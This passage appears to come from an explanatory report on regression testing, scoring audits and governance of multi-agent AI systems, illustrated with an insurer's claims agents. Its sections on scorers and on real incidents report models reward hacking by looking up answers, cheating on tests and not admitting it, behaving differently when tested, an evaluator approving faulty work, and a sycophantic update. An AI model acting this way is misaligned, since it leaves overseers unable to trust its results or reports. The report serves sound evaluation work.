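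A new version of a tool can also accept the same request but do something different with it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports an example in GitHub's tool for creating code repositories. If the agent gives only a name, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. An agent that relies on the newer default could therefore publish private code if its request goes to the older version. In a database tool called DBHub, an older version changed data in "read-only" mode, while a newer one refused the same request. The agent saw the same description for both versions, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the difference.

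Pinning a tool's version helps, but the tool's responses can still change. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 real tools over eleven weeks and found that 7 changed their responses while their version numbers stayed the same. The paper proposes sending a live tool a set of test requests and comparing its replies with trusted recordings. In an experiment with an agent, this reduced the number of tasks affected by an altered tool from 15 to 9 out of 16. The agent's task success stayed the same, so measuring only that would have missed both the harm and the improvement. The method misses changes that the test requests don't trigger and side effects that don't appear in a reply.

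Suppose the insurer's policy database used to return deductibles in cents and now returns them in euros. The intake agent receives 200 instead of 20,000 and records a deductible of EUR 2. The payout becomes

(120,000 − 200) × 80 / 100 = 95,840 cents,

or EUR 958.40, which is EUR 158.40 too much. R03 passes because the figure matches the database, and R04 passes because the calculation is right. The regression harness passes too, because its recorded reply still contains 20,000.

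To detect this, the insurer could look up a few test policies in the live database every day and compare the answers with the recordings. If they differ, a person should find out why before anyone updates the recordings, because simply replacing them would make the wrong deductible the new baseline.

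## Telling a real regression from noise and scoring errors

A test case can fail even when nobody has changed anything, because a live model can give different answers to the same stored claim. When the insurer's new version fails a case that the old one passed, the engineers have to find out whether the failure came from the change, random variation in the model's answers, or a scoring error.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

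A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the output should be the same every time.

Even with random sampling turned off, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. That size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the result because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences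 are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the processors can also change the output.

One different token can change an agent's whole approach. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same coding agent at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

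The test environment can also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same model and agent harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical computer tasks, under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let agents use approaches that would otherwise have run out of memory. The engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but they didn't measure this effect. The insurer should therefore run the old and new versions on the same machines, alternating between the two versions.

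### How much scores vary between identical runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more stable.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced variation between runs in a test in *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026), where a small model attempted 150 school mathematics problems. Ten repeat runs at temperature 0.7 scored between 81.3% and 86.0%, while five runs at temperature 0 differed by only one problem. Small differences probably have less opportunity to grow in a short calculation than in a long agent run.

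An average score can stay stable while results on individual cases vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times on 32 test points. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

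### How many runs a comparison needs

If a version passes a share *p* of *n* independent cases, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 50 cases and a 90% pass rate, that is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042, or 4.2 points.

With 50 cases, each version's score has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is about √2 × 4.2 = 6.0 points. The two scores have to be about 12 points apart to differ significantly at the 5% level, so a fall from 90% to 85% is weak evidence of a regression.

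To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 85%, the insurer needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

independent runs of each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same formula but tests only for a fall, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. That is reasonable for a regression test if the engineers decide on it before they see the results.

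| Real fall in the pass rate | Runs per version, testing for any difference | Runs per version, testing only for a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 683 | 538 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 | 155 |
| 90% to 70% | 59 | 47 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise. Running the 50 stored claims 14 times each is enough to show whether the new version is worse on those claims, but a conclusion about all claims also requires more varied cases.

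Repeating a large test set can be expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for their 500 tasks, detecting a 2-point change typically takes nine full runs of each version, and a 1-point change takes 36.

### Comparing the same cases

Both versions usually find the same claims hard, so comparing them case by case removes much of the noise. Let *b* be the share of cases that only the old version passes, and *c* the share that only the new version passes. The fall in the pass rate is *b* − *c*, and the number of cases needed is about

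*n* = 7.85 × (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / (*b* − *c*)².

The table applies this to a fall from 90% to 85%.

| How the failures overlap | *b* | *c* | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two versions fail independently | 13.5% | 8.5% | 683 |
| They mostly fail on the same cases | 7% | 2% | 275 |
| The new version breaks some cases and fixes none | 5% | 0% | 150 |

Pairing works even better when combined with repeated runs. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the gap between two models' scores must reach 11 points to be significant without either method, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. In Arnob's test, a rule that treated any 3-point gap as a regression would have raised a false alarm in 10 of 45 comparisons between identical runs, while a paired test raised none.

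If each case runs once on each version, the engineers can compare the versions using only the cases whose result changed. If the versions don't really differ, each of those cases is equally likely to have broken or improved. If six cases broke and none improved, the probability of a result at least this one-sided is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. If six broke and one improved, it is 12.5%, which could easily be chance.

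This is an exact form of McNemar's test. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that the test treats every outcome as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the outcomes would change on a rerun. If the engineers run each case several times, they can instead compare its number of successes, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. A case that drops from five passes out of five to three then counts as worse.

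None of this is necessary for a test that runs only code, where a single new failure is enough to show a regression. A wrong payment by a live agent is a fault, however rare it is. If the old version pays EUR 760 just as often, the fault is old rather than a regression, but the insurer still has to fix it.

### Passing every time

The metric pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts at a case succeed. Unlike an average pass rate, it shows how consistently an agent handles the same claim correctly. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and the attempts are independent, pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

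For a whole test set, pass^k can't be calculated from the average pass rate. Suppose 40 of the insurer's 50 cases always pass and the other ten pass half the time. The average is 90%, but pass^5 is

(40 × 1 + 10 × 0.5⁵) / 50 = 0.81.

One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues shows the same effect. It solved 63.5% of tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^5 would have been 0.635⁵, or about 10%, but the measured figure was 49.1%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that repeated attempts are often not independent, which is another reason to measure pass^k directly.

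Consistency is especially important for an insurer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that inconsistent approvals or denials erode users' trust. It also recommends measuring whether an agent's steps and costs vary between runs, because varying steps make audits harder.

A rule that blocks a release whenever any case fails can be too strict for a live agent. If each of 50 cases passes 99% of the time, all 50 pass in only about 61% of full runs (0.99⁵⁰), so the rule would block an unchanged system about 39% of the time. Engineers should rerun a failed case several times on both versions before they blame the change.

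### When the scorer is wrong

More runs don't help if the expected answers are wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks that OpenAI had previously recommended. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty and has withdrawn its recommendation.

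Some of the tests required details that the task never mentioned, so they rejected correct programs. The insurer's scorer would make this mistake if it rejected a letter for saying "800 euros" instead of "EUR 800". Other tests accepted incomplete programs. The scorer would likewise accept incomplete work if it only checked that the agent had sent a payment.

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because it is better than the one the test designer expected. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. If a capable model fails a test case in every one of many attempts, the case is usually broken.

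A model judge can also change while the agent stays the same, and keeping the same model name doesn't fully prevent this. Arnob cites documentation in which Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind a model's name fixed but says that the software serving the model can change. The insurer could keep 40 rejection letters that claims managers have already marked and have the judge score them before every comparison. If the judge's verdicts on those letters shift, the insurer should investigate the judge before drawing conclusions about the agent.

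An inaccurate judge also makes real regressions harder to see. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good letters and 40% of bad ones. If the share of good letters falls from 90% to 85%, the measured pass rate falls only from 89.5% to 86.75%. Detecting this drop without pairing takes about 2,170 runs per version, compared with about 680 if the judge made no errors.

A scorer can also give credit for the wrong reason. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain did the work for Cursor, which makes a coding tool and competing models. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known solution, usually from the public web, instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

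The score fell much less than 63% would suggest, so the model could probably solve many of those tasks without looking up the answer. But the original score did not separate the ability to solve tasks from the ability to look up answers. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

### Auditing a scorer by hand

The insurer could check its scorer like this:

1. Collect every case whose result differs between the two versions, plus 30 random passes and 30 random failures. The passes matter because nobody normally investigates them.
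2. Hide the score and the version from the reviewers. Jain's automated auditor likewise did not see whether a run had passed.
3. Have two claims handlers judge each result from the claim form and the policy, without consulting each other. A third settles any disagreement. In OpenAI's audit, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before reading the automatic analysis.
4. Read the log to see how the agent reached the result. A payout of EUR 800 deserves no credit if the agent found the expected answer in a test file.
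5. Count wrong passes and wrong failures separately, because they have different causes and costs.
6. Correct the scorer and rescore the saved outputs of both versions.

A small audit can find common mistakes but can't rule out rare ones. If 10% of passes were wrong, a sample of 30 passes would include no wrong ones about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The scoring error in the *Maat* study shows why step 4 is worth the effort.

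### How a fixed set of cases loses value

Even with a good scorer and enough runs, the engineers measure performance only on the stored cases, which become less informative as they are used for tuning. Suppose the engineers try ten equally good prompts, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and keep the one that scores best on 50 cases. If the results are independent, the winner will score about 96% on average, although it will do no better than the others on new claims. The insurer should keep a second set of cases that nobody uses for tuning and run it only before a release.

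Published cases can also end up in a model's training data. OpenAI found this contamination in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it had used before SWE-Bench Pro, and concluded that the scores no longer meaningfully measured coding ability. For this reason, Gray Swan keeps the test items private in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests.

Live cases change even if the test set doesn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The insurer might start to receive flood claims that none of its stored cases resemble. It can regularly add recent claims to the test set and report their results separately, so that scores on the old cases remain comparable.

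Some models exploit weaknesses in a test instead of doing the task. Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios and published the results in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. Because cheating rates vary so much between models, an insurer that changes its model should audit its scorer again, even if the scorer worked well with the old one.

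A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Jain describes an agent asked to fix an old bug in the program jq. The test computer already had a repaired version of jq installed, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It inferred that the bug had already been fixed and went looking for the published solution. The insurer's test claims could contain similar clues, such as the same frozen date in every case. More realistic cases help, but Jain considers the general problem unsolved. The insurer can at least compare the error rate in its tests with the rate in a hand-checked sample of live claims.

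### Changes that passed the tests and failed users

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software that serves the models:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long contexts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
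- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, engineers installed a faulty configuration that occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- **A missing token.** Engineers rewrote the code that picks tokens and removed an old workaround, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely token.

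The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching on debugging tools could change its behaviour. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company also says it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

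By the sample-size formula, an ordinary test had little chance of finding the first fault early. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a 90% pass rate on single-request tests would have fallen only to 89.3%. Detecting that drop would take about 28,000 independent runs per version. When 16% of requests were misrouted, about 100 runs would have been enough, but only if they had gone through the affected servers at the right time. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on its live systems.

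In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so running them more times would not have prevented the failure. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. It has since said it will block a release over concerns like the testers' even when the measurements look good.

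A test version can also hide a fault, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic to reproduce a bug that deleted old reasoning, and one of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as its customers.

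## Use in companies and guidance from public bodies

Several AI companies have described how they divide work among agents in their own products and research. Role charters, handoff contracts and regression harnesses all appear in these accounts in some form, but few of the accounts include measurements of what each one contributed.

### What AI companies specify and measure

Early versions of Anthropic's 2025 research system sometimes started 50 agents to answer a simple question. The engineers therefore wrote rules into the lead agent's prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten agents for complex research. They began testing with about 20 typical questions, which was enough at first because early changes to a prompt can have large effects. For example, a rise in the success rate from 30% to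 80% would mean 16 correct answers instead of 6.

Anthropic measured how much better the team did than a single agent, so the result is weak evidence for the effect of the delegation rules alone. Anthropic also reports that after an agent tried out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description to be clearer, later agents finished their tasks in 40% less time.

In a March 2026 account of agents that build whole applications, Anthropic describes something close to a handoff contract. A planner turned a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the program in stages called sprints, and an evaluator tested it. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a "sprint contract" defining what "done" meant. One such contract had 27 criteria for a single part of a game-making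 program.

The evaluator needed as much work as the contract. At first it found real faults but then gave reasons to approve the program anyway. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that a person would have disputed and rewrote its prompt several times.

A single agent given the same request produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The team's game worked, with some rough edges, but cost more than 20 times as much. Each setup was run only once, and the team had three agents instead of one, so the comparison cannot show what the contract added.

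Charters can be much shorter when code can check the result. Zhang, Peng and colleagues had 1,000 agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The lead agent had to split up the work, and the 999 helpers had to ask the lead when a task was unclear. They claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database, and a grader checked each proof they submitted.

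The team finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier, smaller team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had taken 11 days and used, by Anthropic's account, about six billion output tokens. The larger team used a third as many tokens, but it also had a newer model and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, so the saving doesn't show how much its organisation helped. The insurer could use this approach for payouts, which code can recalculate, but not for rejection letters.

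OpenAI's documentation explains how to set up handoffs and checks but doesn't report any measurements of their effects. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to first decide which agent is responsible for the answer the user sees. A handoff can carry structured data or a filtered version of the conversation. OpenAI also supplies standard text about handoffs to put at the start of each agent's prompt, and says models respond more reliably with it.

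According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. With these checks alone, the insurer would examine the customer's claim form and the last message, but not the handoff of the EUR 760 payout from assessment to payment. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect, which here is the bank transfer. The developer can also make the run pause there until a person approves the call.

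Anthropic tested role descriptions in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Some groups were prompted to form their own teams, others had prescribed roles such as programming or play-testing, and others had to take assignments from one agent designated as CEO. The prompts made little difference, but all the games were bad, so the task may have been too hard for better roles to show a benefit.

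### One person and nine agents

A small business can use ordinary files to combine roles, handoffs and approvals. *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge* (Gölles, 2026) describes nine agents that prepare meetings, draft quotes, look after existing customers and write content. Only Gölles talks to customers.

Each agent is a folder. One file contains its role and rules, another its permissions, and a third its current work. New tasks arrive as files in an inbox folder. For example, when the presales agent's work leads to a sale, that agent puts a file in the inbox of the agent for existing customers. Version-control software keeps the history of every folder, so Gölles can see when a rule changed.

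Every role includes something the agent must never do. The content agent must never publish, and the agent that maintains the others must never release a change without permission. For the first seven weeks, these limits were only sentences in prompts, which Gölles calls "a polite request and not much more". In September 2026, Gölles added rules that make the software block forbidden actions.

The permissions of outside systems go further. The agents can put drafts into the mailbox, but their account has no permission to send email, so no prompt can make them send one. Quotes go through a stricter procedure:

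1. Gölles asks for a quote, perhaps by voice message. The message counts as an order to prepare the quote and never as approval.
2. The quotes agent prepares a preview with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents.
3. Gölles reads the preview and approves it, which creates an approval file with the same checksum.
4. A small program writes the quote into the business software only if the two checksums match. It has no way of deleting anything.

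The insurer could use this procedure for large payouts. If a claims manager approved EUR 800 and an agent then changed the amount to EUR 760, the checksums would no longer match. Like a signature, matching checksums would not show that the amount was right. A single working set-up also can't show how many errors the design prevents. That set-up relies on one person having time to read every preview.

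### The Australian report

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts deployments by how much control an organisation has over the agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The three claims agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on common rules | Insurers and repair firms share a claims platform |
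| Open environment | No central authority | A customer's own agent contacts the insurer over the internet |

The last example is easy to overlook because the insurer may count only the three agents it controls. If a customer uses an AI agent to file the claim, a fourth agent joins the system. The insurer can still check what that agent submits but can't write its charter.

Reid and colleagues expect agent teams to put four governance practices under stress, even in a single organisation:

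| Practice | What makes it harder in a team | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: finding out who caused a result | The evidence is scattered across several agents' contexts | Log every action and handoff under a separate identity for each running agent |
| Authorisation: making sure each action has permission | An agent without permission can ask one that has it | Narrow permissions at each delegation and check them again before every privileged action |
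| Oversight: keeping people able to understand and intervene | Agents act faster than people can review | Limit each reviewer's workload and plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice |
| Evaluation: deciding whether the system is fit for use | Agents that pass tests alone can fail together | Test the assembled system and inject faults at the handoffs |

They recommend stating each agent's task explicitly in its context and naming a person accountable for it. Testing should begin in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, and become more realistic as confidence grows.

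They consider structured handoffs among the most valuable technical investments. In their example, one agent on a claims team sends another a claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and list of documents instead of a paragraph. In another example, a travel-booking agent receives a free-text request with no departure airport, assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. A form with an empty airport field would have made the agent stop and ask.

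Chen and colleagues' results with unchecked JSON showed that a fixed format doesn't make the contents right. The recommendation is therefore strongest if software also compares the fields with their sources.

Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A record of who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have made the mistake easier to see.

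### Singapore's framework and the force of official guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) addresses similar topics in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published the first version in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow rules instead of one "all-powerful" agent. It also advises enforcing human approval through software rather than a prompt where possible, and having testers attempt forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work. The May version also recommends a formal process for changes, since a small change can have large effects in a complex system.

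The framework includes an example of how to decide which actions need approval. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether somebody could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets and similar reversible requests | 60% | The agent, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
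| Partly reversible changes, such as repairs to links between systems | 30% | The agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix |
| Security changes and releases of new software | 10% | People only |

Dayos says replacing its old ticket system saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. This figure does not measure how often the agent gets things right.

None of this guidance is legally binding. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the framework as a best-practice guide. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), calls it a living document and says IMDA is developing guidelines for testing agents. The Australian report makes no policy recommendations, and its disclaimer says it does not commit the government to a particular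 course of action.

Both documents are voluntary for insurers, but the laws on insurance and personal data apply whether a person or an agent handles the claim. Companies can also bind themselves by contract. For instance, the participants in a shared claims platform would sign an agreement that sets out their obligations and who is liable when an agent causes a loss.

### Who owns the documents

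A charter or contract needs an owner who notices when it is out of date. The insurer could divide the work like this:

| Document | Owner | Reasons to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Role charter | The person accountable for that agent | A new model, tool or permission, or a violation |
| Handoff contract | The owners of both agents, with a claims manager to settle disagreements | A new business rule, a change in the data either agent needs, or frequent false alarms |
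| Regression cases and baseline | Somebody who does not tune the agents | A change to a charter or contract, a failure on a live claim, or a new kind of claim |

One person should also answer for the whole result, for the same reason that the teams in the safety experiments needed a safety lead.

Suppose the insurer starts selling a policy that applies the percentage before the deductible. Under this policy, EUR 760 is the correct payout for the claim of EUR 1,200, but customers with the old policy must still get EUR 800. The old formula appears in the assessment agent's charter, in rule R04 of the contract, in the safety document and in the expected test results. If the engineers change only the charter, R04 will reject every correct payout under the new policy. If they change only R04, its feedback will contradict the charter.

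A safe change would take these steps:

1. The claims department approves the new rule and works out the expected payouts by hand.
2. The owners of the two agents add a field for the policy version to the contract, and R04 uses it to pick the formula.
3. The engineers update the charter, the safety document and the test cases, and keep the old cases.
4. They run the handoff tests, including one that swaps the two formulas, and then the whole workflow.
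5. New claims go to the new version while claims already in progress finish on the old one.

Anthropic uses a similar last step for its research system. It runs the old and new versions at the same time and gradually moves traffic to the new one, because agents may be in the middle of a job when an update arrives.

A new model is another reason to review these documents, even if they are all still accurate. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has separate advice on how the model handles approvals and subagents, and on instructions written for earlier models. An instruction that corrected a fault in an older model may make a newer one too cautious.

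A newer model can make some parts unnecessary. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, Anthropic's engineer removed the sprints and the grading after each one from the application-building team, because the newer model could work coherently for more than two hours without them. Removing one part at a time worked better than an earlier attempt to cut many at once, which had failed and made it hard to tell which parts mattered.

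This applies to instructions that make up for a model's weaknesses. The assessment agent, however, lacks permission to send money so that an error or an attack does less damage, and a better model is no reason to grant that permission.

### What the upkeep costs

Most of the cost is people's time. Suppose a full run of the insurer's workflow costs EUR 0.20. Testing 50 stored claims 14 times on both the old and the new version takes 1,400 runs and costs EUR 280. If a claims specialist and an engineer together spend eight hours on the change at EUR 80 an hour, that adds EUR 640. The total is EUR 920, the same as 23 underpayments of EUR 40. That is reasonable for a rule that affects thousands of claims but excessive for a small wording change in a letter, for which the insurer could rerun only the letter tests.

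The number of documents grows with the number of agents, and the number of handoffs can grow much faster. Nine agents in a chain have eight handoffs. If each can send work to any other, there are 9 × 8 = 72 possible routes, though many could share a contract. OpenAI warns that splitting work among agents too early adds prompts, logs and approval steps without necessarily improving the work.

### One agent or several

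The best recent evidence for using a single agent comes from tasks in which the facts need to be considered together. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic gave four agents different sets of facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong choice, and the right one depended on facts that only one agent knew. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic designed the task to be hard for groups, but an insurer could easily create the same problem by giving one agent the policy and another the customer's letters.

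In the fantasy-game experiment, agents also merged a smaller share of their code changes into the common program as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, and the share fell most steeply with older models. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of their changes.

Teams do better when the work divides easily. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum and mutual review. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's finds were in places where the separate agents hadn't been told to look, and in the core code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. They found only 12 of the same flaws, so there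 is a case for using both.

*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field called Agent Management Science, which would study how to organise and oversee agents. The paper starts from research on human organisations, including contingency theory, which holds that the best structure depends on the situation, and groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on one view too early.

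They applied these ideas to 23 very hard mathematics problems, using GPT-6.1 Sol throughout:

| Organisation | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| A team of four | 57% |
| An organisation that works in phases | 78% |

Agents left to themselves tended to stick to one line of reasoning. The phased organisation explored alternatives and had a team check each promising answer. The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. The rise from 8 to 18 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the five-problem difference between the team of four and the phased organisation is weaker evidence.

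On another benchmark, ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues tested the same ten agents as one group and as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task and gained up to 13 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier comparison, in which teams did far better than a single agent on financial analysis and far worse on step-by-step planning.

Lattimer and colleagues point out that engineers, unlike people's managers, can rewind agents and replay the same work under a different structure. The insurer could use its regression harness to test a structure in which one agent reads the claim and calculates the payout, and another makes the payment. This would remove the handoff where the order of deductible and percentage was lost, and the insurer would have one fewer contract to maintain. The agent that decides the amount still could not send the money. If the two-agent version does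 at least as well on the same stored claims, the insurer has little reason to keep the third agent.
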